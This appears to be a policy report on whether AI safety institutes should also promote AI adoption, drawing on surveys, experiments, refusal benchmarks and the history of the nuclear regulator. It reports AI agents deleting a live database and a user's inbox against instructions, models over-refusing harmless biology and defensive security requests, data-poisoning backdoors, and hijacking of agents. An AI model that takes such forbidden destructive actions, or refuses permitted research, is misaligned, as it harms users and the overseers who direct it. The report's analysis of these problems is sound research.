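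A promotional role can also make a body's warnings about AI more credible, because they go against its interest as a promoter. A safety-only body has an interest in making risks look large, since its budget depends on them. Separating the tasks can therefore make reassurances more credible but give sceptics a new reason to doubt warnings.

An institute may also avoid publishing bad news about companies whose cooperation it needs. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that forceful criticism of a developer could threaten future cooperation. Companies can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found. Adoption work can make an institute more dependent on a company it tests, for example if it also needs that company's help with a pilot project that a minister has already announced.

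But adoption work can give a government leverage over AI companies. If an institute's tests influence public purchasing, the government can make full access for testers a condition of sale. The institute would then rely less on the goodwill of companies, at least those that want government contracts. Wählisch recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and warns that an institute without them could become an extension of industrial policy.

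### Arguments for and against separate bodies

The theory offers some support for giving the job of promoting adoption to another body. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers does best by giving one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other those that are easiest to measure. The employer can then strongly reward measurable results without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. Governments have separated conflicting goals before, as Congress did when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

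Giving each goal to a separate agency also has drawbacks. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) describes coordination as an "inevitable" challenge when Congress delegates power to several agencies. Biber argues that it would be silly to have different agencies manage logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they would constantly have to negotiate or the government would need another agency to coordinate them. That agency would itself have to balance all the goals.

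Some adoption work is easier to separate from safety work than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers can't always separate tasks, since a worker making a product can work faster by taking less care. Similarly, having two agencies run the same security tests on AI agents would waste money and staff. Advising a hospital on how to reorganise its paperwork is much easier to separate from testing for biological threats, and lobbying against a foreign law is easier still.

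Tirole shows that one body may be bad at investigating both sides of a question. This answers another objection to separation, that a safety-only body may ignore the benefits of AI. Suppose an investigator has a 60% chance of finding evidence for a policy if they look for it, and the same chance of finding evidence against. The government acts only if the evidence points one way, and it rewards the investigator only if it acts. Looking for one kind of evidence gives a 60% chance of a reward. Looking for both takes twice the work and reduces the chance to 48%, because the investigator may find evidence on both sides. The investigator will therefore look at only one side. Two separate investigators can both have reason to search if the government rewards each of them when their side prevails.

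This is an argument for having one body measure AI's benefits and another its dangers, but it assumes that the government can't reward thorough investigation directly. Separate advocates also have reason to hide evidence that hurts their case. A safety institute that found a model unexpectedly useful might not mention it, and an adoption agency might keep quiet about an accident. A duty to publish all results would help in both cases.

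Goals can still conflict when they belong to different agencies. Biber describes two ways of managing this. In the first, an agency responsible for a neglected goal comments on another agency's decisions. Congress used this approach in 1986, when it told the federal agency that licenses hydroelectric dams to take wildlife agencies' comments more seriously. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the licensing agency then attached more environmental conditions to its licences. But the deciding agency can ignore such comments, and agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other. In the second, an agency can block decisions that fail to meet a minimum standard. This protects the neglected goal better but leads to more disputes and litigation.

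A safety institute without regulatory power could use only the first approach. It might lose many arguments with an adoption agency that had more money and more ministerial support, but ministers would see the disagreement and have to take responsibility for resolving it. If one institute did both jobs, its director could settle the same conflict by moving staff from safety to adoption without telling ministers.

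A government can also keep both tasks in one organisation but give the safety unit its own budget, staff and right to publish. The units can then share tests and computing facilities, but the director cannot spend the safety budget on other work. This arrangement protects credibility less, because the safety findings and the promotional work would still carry the same institution's name.

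## Whether testing and trust raise adoption: surveys and experiments

If distrust is holding back the use of AI, many non-users should cite safety worries, and credible reassurance should change some of their minds. Surveys of firms offer modest support for this. Most firms without AI say they have no use for it or lack the skills, while worries about privacy and the law are common mainly among firms that have seriously considered using it. Experiments show that labels and accuracy figures can affect people's trust and choices, but most of these experiments took place in artificial settings.

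### Why firms do not use AI

Official surveys in the EU, Britain and the United States all include questions about barriers to AI adoption, but they cover different firms and list different answer options. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

| | EU, 2025 | UK, February–May 2025 | North Carolina, November 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms asked | Non-users with 10 or more staff that had considered AI | Users and non-users with 5 or more staff | Firms not planning to use AI in the next six months |
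| No use for AI | 18% | 71% | 63% |
| Lack of skills or knowledge | 70% | 60% | 22% lack knowledge, 6% lack skilled staff |
| Cost | Not in the same series | 23% | 7% |
| Safety, security or legal worry | 54% legal uncertainty, 53% data protection | 28% unclear regulation, 22% ethics | 22% privacy or security |

The European figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains what they measure. Only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI without using it, and another 20% already used it. The other 69% or so had never considered it, and Eurostat has no data on why.

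*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the reasons for not using AI as shares of all firms, including those that were not asked. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% lacked expertise, 8% worried about data protection, 7.5% were unsure of the legal consequences and 5.7% found AI too expensive. Only 2.1% said that AI was not useful to them, from which Markeviciute infers that most firms see its potential. This may overstate AI's popularity, because only firms that had considered using AI were asked, and a firm that sees no use for it is unlikely to have considered it.

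Researchers working for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone, about 9% of those they tried to reach. They asked firms that did not use AI "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" and asked users what had prevented them in the past. The published list of answers included unclear regulation and ethical concerns but had no separate entry for security, so the survey may understate concern about security.

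DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that cited them rated them as significant. However, only 22% of firms cited them. Multiplying the two figures shows that ethical concerns were a significant barrier for about 18% of all firms. The same calculation gives about 44% for having no identified use, 36% for lack of skills and 20% for unclear regulation.

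The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms responded, a response rate of around 10%. Nationally, 18% of firms used AI. For North Carolina, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) also reports why firms had no plans to use it. The state's adoption rate is close to the national one, but firms elsewhere may have different reasons.

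Firms seem to worry more about rules as they get closer to using AI. In the British survey, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI cited unclear regulation, compared with 28% of all firms. More than half of the European firms that had considered AI cited legal uncertainty. A firm has little reason to think about liability until it plans to use AI, for example by giving a system its customer records.

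About 6% of EU firms had considered AI but did not use it and worried about data protection. If reassurance led all of them to adopt it, adoption would rise from 20% to roughly 26%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because at least 44% of these firms must also lack expertise, given how many firms cited each reason. But reassurance could also reach some of the 69% of firms that had never considered AI, if distrust was the reason.

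Regulation plays a smaller role in newer British data. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 12% in late 2023. When asked about the previous three months, 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed adoption. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reported by around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, and cost affected 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size. Fewer firms reported problems with regulation.

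The barriers firms report are a poor predictor of which firms will adopt AI. Denmark and Finland have the highest adoption rates in the EU, at 42% and 37.8%, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Yet their medium-sized firms are more likely than the EU average to report a lack of expertise. Firms may discover what they lack by trying to use AI. Early adopters' reasons for using AI also did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries, according to TechInformed's report on a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

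DSIT's researchers also interviewed 100 of the British firms at greater length. Most said their concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their adoption of AI. Exceptions included a transport firm that tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable and did not install more. Better testing before the sale might have spared the firm a failed trial, but it would not have increased adoption of those cameras.

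Some firms did ask for help that a public tester could give, such as a list of approved, reputable tools. Others wanted to see AI succeed in a business like theirs. The foreword to *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms, names cost, skills and the need for proof that AI works as the main barriers. Tests of usefulness could supply that proof. An evaluation of whether a model helps people make a pathogen would not show that AI works for a firm, or whether a supplier may keep the firm's customer data.

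Even a relevant test may not suit a particular workplace. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, heard that inaccurate and untrustworthy models were barriers to adoption. But the forum's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* warns that public benchmarks can hide the judgement that real cases require. It calls for short evaluation notes that describe the context of use and accompany a system from pilot to wider deployment.

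### Trust and use among workers and the public

Employees who avoid AI appear more worried than their employers. Nearly half of workers who don't use it have ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security, according to Gallup data in *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026). Others fear being replaced or feel unprepared. A manager who answers a survey for a firm may not know about these objections or count them as barriers.

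Managers may also not know who already uses AI. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used it for work or education in May and June 2026, far more than the share of firms that reported using it. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a worker might use AI only for an evening course. But some employees use AI at work before their employer formally decides to adopt it, so a certificate aimed at purchasing departments would miss some use.

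*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest international study of how much people trust and use AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Although 66% used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use systems they don't fully trust.

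Countries where more people trusted AI also tended to use it more. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 72% of employees regularly used it at work, compared with 39% and 49% in advanced economies. This fits the argument that trust raises adoption, but the two groups of countries also differ in other ways. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, better-educated people, who may trust and use AI more. People who see AI as a route to a better job may also be keener to use it, whatever they think of its safety.

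Using AI can also create trust in it. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful may trust it more afterwards, which would produce a correlation between trust and use even if trust had no effect on the decision to try it. This fits the British interviews, in which firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they had a limited understanding of how it would work in their business. Experience might reassure such firms more than a test report would.

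In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, trust fell while use rose. This suggests that trust doesn't have to rise before use does. Convenience, competition and better products may have outweighed the loss of trust. Use might have grown faster if trust had held up, but the surveys can't show by how much. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over several years and checking whether changes in trust come before changes in use.

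Most of these surveys also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems during testing. Those incidents may have made security a more common reason for caution.

### Labels, accuracy figures and warnings

Experiments can separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of experience. If researchers randomly assign people to see a label or a warning, any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, is due to what they saw. It is much harder to give participants a choice that resembles a firm's decision to buy a system and keep using it.

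Certification labels seem to help when people consider hypothetical uses of AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences. This is the most direct evidence for the argument from trust, but respondents only had to say they would use a system. A real buyer also has to pay for it, train staff and connect it to existing software. The survey questions also drew attention to the label, which a busy customer might ignore.

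Stating a model's accuracy can influence people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which participants made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then revise their own. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected how much they trusted it, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they observed. A published test score may therefore matter most before people have used the system themselves, and lose influence if the system performs differently in their work.

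Evidence of good performance does not always encourage use. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. A detailed test report could have the same effect, because it lists the failures of a system that may still be better than the alternative. A simple pass label might persuade more people, but it would hide those failures.

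*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later study by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. For some users, keeping control may therefore raise adoption more than a better test result would.

Warnings can usefully reduce reliance on AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately.

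Reassurance, by contrast, might lead people to trust AI too much and accept wrong outputs. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are self-reported and don't show that labels caused the problem.

Suppose that one output in ten is wrong and that a user checks 80% of outputs, catching every error in those. Two errors per hundred outputs then get through. A certification scheme leads the user to a system that makes half as many errors, but because of the label the user checks only 60% of outputs. Two errors per hundred still get through, so the improvement is lost. If the user checks only half, more errors get through than before.

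British firms already differ in how carefully they check AI output. Among those using AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. In the interviews, however, firms usually left checking to whoever was using the tool, and few had a set procedure. Some interviewees said they trusted AI because they believed it had been rigorously tested or it came from a well-known brand. An official label could strengthen that trust, but employees might still not know which tasks the tests had covered.

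A label that lists the tested version and task, the error rate and what still needs checking would be safer than a general mark of approval, but busy users might not read it. A government could test the label's effect by randomly giving it to some offices and only the usual product information to others, then recording purchases, continued use, checking and mistakes for several months. The results would show whether the label increased worthwhile use or only total use.

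### AI agents and the cost of insecurity

The case that safety work raises adoption is strongest for AI agents. An agent can send messages, change files and run code, so an error or attack can do damage before anyone reviews the output. In the British survey, only 7% of AI-using firms used agents. Among firms that used or planned to use each technology, 32% reported significant barriers to implementing agents, compared with 18% for text generation. The survey did not measure how much of that difference was due to security, and only 194 firms answered the question about agents.

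*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that security is the main obstacle to adopting AI agents. It describes an agent that deleted a live database at the startup Replit in 2025, despite instructions not to. Another agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. Such incidents give organisations a good reason to wait, but they do not show how many have waited. For government, Mahmood relies mainly on a statement from the US institute that security concerns "hinder adoption today", and also blames a risk-averse culture. If that culture would lead officials to delay anyway, better security might not change their decision.

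Mahmood divides the security problem into three parts, and testing does not help equally with all of them:

- In hijacking, an attacker takes control of an agent in use. Testers can try such attacks and measure how often they succeed.
- In model poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to give a model with 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour. The model can behave normally until someone uses the trigger, so passing a test offers limited reassurance.
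- Agents can also misbehave without an attacker, and developers have no method that guarantees reliable behaviour.

The paper recommends security standards for developers, guidance for organisations that deploy agents and research into reliability. The stated purpose of this safety work is adoption, and an institute could do most of it without promoting any company's product. One proposal would make security standards a condition of military contracts, which would give developers a reason to improve the product as well as its reputation but could delay purchases.

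The US institute asked the public for information about the security of AI agents and received about 400 submissions, according to its March 2026 presentation to a NIST advisory committee. The topics included threats specific to agents, ways to measure and improve their security, gaps in existing cybersecurity practices, and methods of limiting and monitoring what agents can access. The response shows considerable interest in the problem, but it can't be used to estimate what share of organisations delayed adopting an agent for security reasons, because the respondents are not a representative sample and security companies have an interest in stressing the danger.

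The institute also planned online discussions with the White House science office in spring 2026 about barriers to AI in health care, financial services and education. The organisers wanted examples of both successful and unsuccessful adoption, which is better than collecting complaints alone because a worry equally common in both groups is unlikely to explain the failures. The institute intended to use the discussions to choose evaluations that could lower barriers, and to publish the remaining barriers for other agencies to address. For example, an evaluation might help a hospital held back by an unreliable model, but not one held back by payment rules.

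These discussions could produce stronger evidence if the institute asked each organisation which system it had considered, who stopped the project and what test result would have changed that person's mind. After publishing the relevant tests, the institute could check whether the projects had resumed. If they had not, the stated security worry may have been only part of the reason for stopping them.

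## Scientific use of AI: what a safety institute can add and what safeguards cost

Biologists and security researchers, unlike most office workers, may find that a model refuses to help them because its developer has added safeguards against people who would use the same answer to cause harm. Safety institutes look for ways around these safeguards, which gives developers a reason to tighten them. An institute's work can therefore make a model safer but less useful to scientists.

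### Why research is the hardest case

Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to protect or to attack. A biologist who wants to neutralise a toxin needs to know how it works, and so does someone who wants to make it more harmful. In computer security, defenders and attackers can even take the same action. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in.

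The framework rates each type of request on five properties. Two cover the potential harm, two cover the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests, and the fifth is technical complexity, which affects both harm and benefit. A developer can use these ratings to decide which types of request are usually worth answering, but not to identify who is making a particular request.

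Better models increase both the potential benefits and the potential harms of using AI in science. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated laboratory in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cut the cost of a method of making proteins by 40% over six rounds of experiments, while people only prepared reagents and handled supplies. It also cites a test of practical virology on which o3, an older OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. Such knowledge could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon.

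### How often models refuse legitimate work

RefusalBench measures refusals of protein design requests. Each of its 47 sets contains three prompts that request the same task for different proteins: a human protein with no biosecurity flag, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from an organism in the highest risk categories. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models five times and used other language models to classify the answers. They also wrote 15 explicitly harmful requests, which asked for practical help making something more dangerous and mentioned no defensive or medical purpose.

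The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

| Model | Harmless human proteins | Highest-risk proteins | Explicitly harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
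| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

On average, the 19 models refused 20% of harmless prompts. Grok and Gemini refused few of these but almost all the explicitly harmful requests, so a model can refuse open requests for help with a weapon without blocking ordinary biology. However, a real attacker would probably disguise the request. A model that refuses broadly might resist disguised requests better, but RefusalBench did not test this.

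It is also unclear how often a model should refuse the highest-risk prompts, because they describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless proteins from its refusal rate for the highest-risk ones, which gives 0.79 for Grok and 0.23 for Opus 4.7. This score counts every refusal to help with a toxin as a success, even though the refusal would hinder a team developing an antitoxin.

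How often Claude models refuse harmless prompts can change quickly from one version to the next. Opus 4.7 refused them more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every highest-risk prompt. The only possible improvement was a rise from 91.5% to 96.2% in refusals for the middle group of pathogens. Refusal rates also varied by task. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein but 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

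Refusals do more damage when a model runs a series of steps on its own, because one refusal can stop the whole project. If refusals were independent, a model that refuses 3% of steps would complete 89% of four-step projects, while one that refuses a third would complete only 20%. In practice, refusals depend on the task, so some projects would run smoothly and others would never finish.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real prompts from a cybersecurity competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to read logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload",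 compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Attackers can avoid these refusals by using models without safeguards. Newer models may behave differently, so these rates are better evidence of which tasks trigger refusals than of how often researchers meet them today.

There is less evidence on chemistry. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which Noever and McKee asked four older models questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while Mistral's model tried to answer all of them. It may have been right to refuse some of them.

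None of these studies measured lost working time or abandoned projects. A researcher who meets a refusal can often rephrase the request or switch to another model, so the refusal rate overstates the disruption to research. Switching is harder for someone whose employer allows only one provider, or whose task needs the most capable model available.

### Access for vetted researchers

The main proposed remedy is to give approved researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions. In outline, a scheme works in four steps:

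1. A university, company or individual researcher applies to the developer, and names the people who will use the model and the work they will do.
2. The developer or an outside body checks the applicants' identities, their employer and the purpose of the project. For work on dangerous pathogens, it can also check that the laboratory holds the necessary permits.
3. The developer relaxes particular safeguards for the approved accounts. A team working on one toxin might get help with that toxin, while the model continues to refuse requests about others.
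4. The developer monitors how the accounts are used, and withdraws access if the work departs from the application or the approval expires.

The permission has to be attached to the account because a model cannot verify what a user types. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often falsely claim authority.

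The effect looks strongest for prompts that also contained attack vocabulary, half of which were refused. But the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, and that only around 6% of all prompts mentioned authorisation, so the finding should be tested on a larger sample.

The general instructions that precede a user's request can also greatly change how often some models refuse. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of these instructions, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by between 27 and 87 points. If a developer relied on such instructions to identify researchers, attackers could easily get around its safeguards.

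There is little public evidence on how well vetted access works. RefusalBench used the companies' public interfaces, and the students in the cybersecurity study could offer only unverified claims, so neither study shows how many refusals an approved account would avoid. A useful trial would send the same requests through approved and ordinary accounts, record how much time researchers saved and check how many applicants with false credentials gained approval.

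Even a good check will admit some attackers and reject some honest researchers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm, and the check stops 90% of those ten but also rejects 5% of the honest applicants. It would admit one attacker and reject about 500 honest researchers. Those rejected are likely to include students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions, who find it hardest to prove who they are. An attacker could also get in by stealing an approved account.

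Vetting therefore makes most sense for requests that are dangerous in the wrong hands. A biologist should not need a background check to redesign a harmless human protein, and the results for Grok and Gemini suggest that more precise safeguards could remove most refusals of such harmless requests for everyone.

### What an institute could contribute

An institute could report how much a safeguard hinders harmless work along with how much protection it provides. When testers measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, they can also run harmless versions of the task and publish both rates. A developer whose model refused everything would then no longer look like the safest.

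A small outside team can do part of this work, as RefusalBench shows, but outsiders usually see only the finished product. Weidener and colleagues could not separate the effects of a model's training from those of any filter around it. However, 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals cited safety policy, which suggests a filter. Developers may supply the US institute with less restricted versions of their models. The institute could then run the same prompts with and without each safeguard, add disguised attacks, and find out which safeguards block many researchers while stopping few attackers.

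Institutes can also keep dangerous test material secure. Weidener and colleagues withheld their explicitly harmful prompts and published a digital fingerprint of each, so anyone who obtains the text through approved channels can confirm it is genuine. A public body could hold a larger collection of such prompts and use it to test new models for developers and researchers.

An institute could advise on which AI abilities justify vetting researchers and how strict the vetting should be. It could also test a vetting scheme by submitting false applications. It is less suited to approving individual researchers, because other authorities have more experience with that. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must already register with the government, and the FBI screens the people who work with those pathogens. An institute that approved applicants would also have a reason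 to defend the scheme when something went wrong.

Research tools need evaluations that test whether their output works. RefusalBench records only whether a model attempts a task, so it counts a confident answer with a useless protein design as full compliance. To find out whether the design works, someone has to make the protein and test it. NIST has laboratories for bioscience, chemistry and materials, which could do some of this work for the US institute. In July 2026 NIST also introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The same approach could show a laboratory which model is reliable for its work.

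### Public programmes for AI in science

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House announced more than $5 billion for it in July 2026. In October, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

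NIST's role in the mission includes a memorandum with the Energy Department's Office of Science. The memorandum combines the two agencies' expertise in AI for fields such as quantum science (Bennet, 2026, *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*). The safety institute has no named part in the two efforts that NIST runs through its manufacturing and infrastructure centres. NIST's AI Consortium also aims to support AI in science.

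The institute could still help the mission. Some of the donated tools come from companies whose models refused a large share of harmless biology requests in RefusalBench. If the mission's scientists face the same safeguards as ordinary customers, some of the credits will be of little use to protein designers. The institute could measure this problem before the programme commits to particular tools. It should not also be responsible for the mission's success, because it tests models from several donors and would then depend on their gifts.

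In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. They pledged to expand researchers' access to AI tools, data, computing power and experimental facilities, and to encourage the use of AI in science, according to *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026). The document is a single page without specific commitments, according to *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026), so it gives safety institutes no duties. Five of the signatories (Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) belong to the international network of safety institutes and could ask their institutes to test the AI tools they provide to researchers.

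The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), issued a month later, links research more closely to safety. Its signatories accept a shared responsibility to protect citizens while supporting research and the wider use of AI. An institute that measured both a model's dangers and its value to scientists would fit that aim better than one that measured only the dangers.

### Research funders or safety evaluators?

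One view is that research funders, not safety institutes, should support scientific use of AI. They know how to compare projects and already pay for equipment and computing time. A safety institute would have to build this expertise from nothing, using staff it needs for testing.

Scientists also have reason to worry about political control. After Germany endorsed the Kyoto Vision, the German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, insisted that scientific principles should come before political ones in research funding, as Curry recounts. In Norway, which had not decided whether to join, the president of the Academy of Science and Letters urged the government to take a clear stand (Rønning, 2026, *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ*). Critics of the initiative fear that it will move money away from universities and weaken academic freedom. A similar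 concern applies to vetted access, since whoever decides which scientists may use the best models also influences which questions they can study. An institute that works closely with security agencies might favour caution or secrecy.

The opposing view is that only evaluators know at what point a model's help for scientists would also help attackers. A funder can judge whether a project is worthwhile, but may not know that a model can now supply a step that used to require years of training. A funder that buys access to such a model for thousands of laboratories could spread a dangerous ability without realising it.

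However, evaluators don't yet know exactly where to draw the line between harmless and dangerous requests. RefusalBench sorted its proteins partly by using health and agriculture authorities' existing lists of dangerous organisms. Models from developers with their own safety teams refused anywhere from 0% to 91.5% of the same harmless prompts. This disagreement gives an institute good reason to study the question, but it doesn't justify letting the institute decide alone which research goes ahead.

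Research funders and safety institutes could share the work without merging. A funder could ask the scientists it supports to record each refusal that delayed their research. The institute could then repeat those requests on current models, find the safeguard responsible and test whether the developer could relax it without giving attackers much help. The funder would still choose the projects, and the institute would only need to expand its existing testing modestly.

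## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry: cases and statistics

Governments once made single agencies responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. In each case, politicians separated the two jobs or rewrote the law after a disaster or a long loss of public trust. Since 2023, Britain has tried a milder arrangement with its financial regulators. The law ranks their objectives, so officials may pursue the second only where it does not harm the first.

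These histories suggest that a duty to promote an industry can weaken an agency's safety work, but also that pressure from politicians can weaken it without such a duty. In *Structured to Fail?*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan (2017) disputes the common view that competing missions explain the best-known regulatory failures, but his statistics show that American regulators with duties besides regulation performed worse on average.

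### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mostly for weapons. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies and also made the commission responsible for both encouraging a commercial nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Congress was driven more by rivalry with other countries than by a need for electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) describes officials' fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

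The commission subsidised companies' reactor research and waived their fuel charges for seven years. Its regulators tried to protect the public without discouraging investors, and they licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building once it gave "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would be safe, but it had to settle the remaining questions before loading fuel. This let construction and research go on together while engineers had little experience with reactors, but a company could spend millions before anyone knew whether its design was safe. Congress wanted even faster progress, though a 1956 bill to make the commission build six pilot plants of its own narrowly failed.

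The two goals conflicted that year when a group of utilities applied to build a reactor in Michigan, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a much more complex design than the usual ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the commission that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, then revealed the panel's doubts to Congress.

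The commission offered its oversight committee in Congress the panel's report only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In August 1956 it voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions later. One commissioner in the majority explained that waiting might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

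In Walker's account, the commissioners cared about safety. They believed that an accident could destroy the industry, and their rules drew on the best science available. But they considered growth a more immediate concern, and they found it easier to assume that science would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

Congress considered separate agencies soon afterwards. Committee staff advised against them, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress instead wrote the expert panel into law, made its reactor reports public and required a public hearing on every application. The commission opposed all three measures but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted. The bill provided $500 million of government accident insurance per reactor, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers.

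These changes did not restore trust. Critics in the 1960s attacked the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promoting and regulating it belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The act gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to an energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

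Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the regulators, many of whom had come from the former agency, had kept some of its promotional outlook after the split.

Later reformers worried that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated too strictly. Its safety-only mandate lasted about fifty years, until Congress told it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to adopt a mission statement under which regulation does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. President Trump ordered further changes in 2025. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, follows five decades of attempts to reform the commission. It finds real gains in efficiency but warns that poorly targeted reforms could damage public confidence.

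### The Federal Aviation Administration

In 1958, after a series of mid-air collisions, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The law required it both to regulate air safety and to promote civil aviation.

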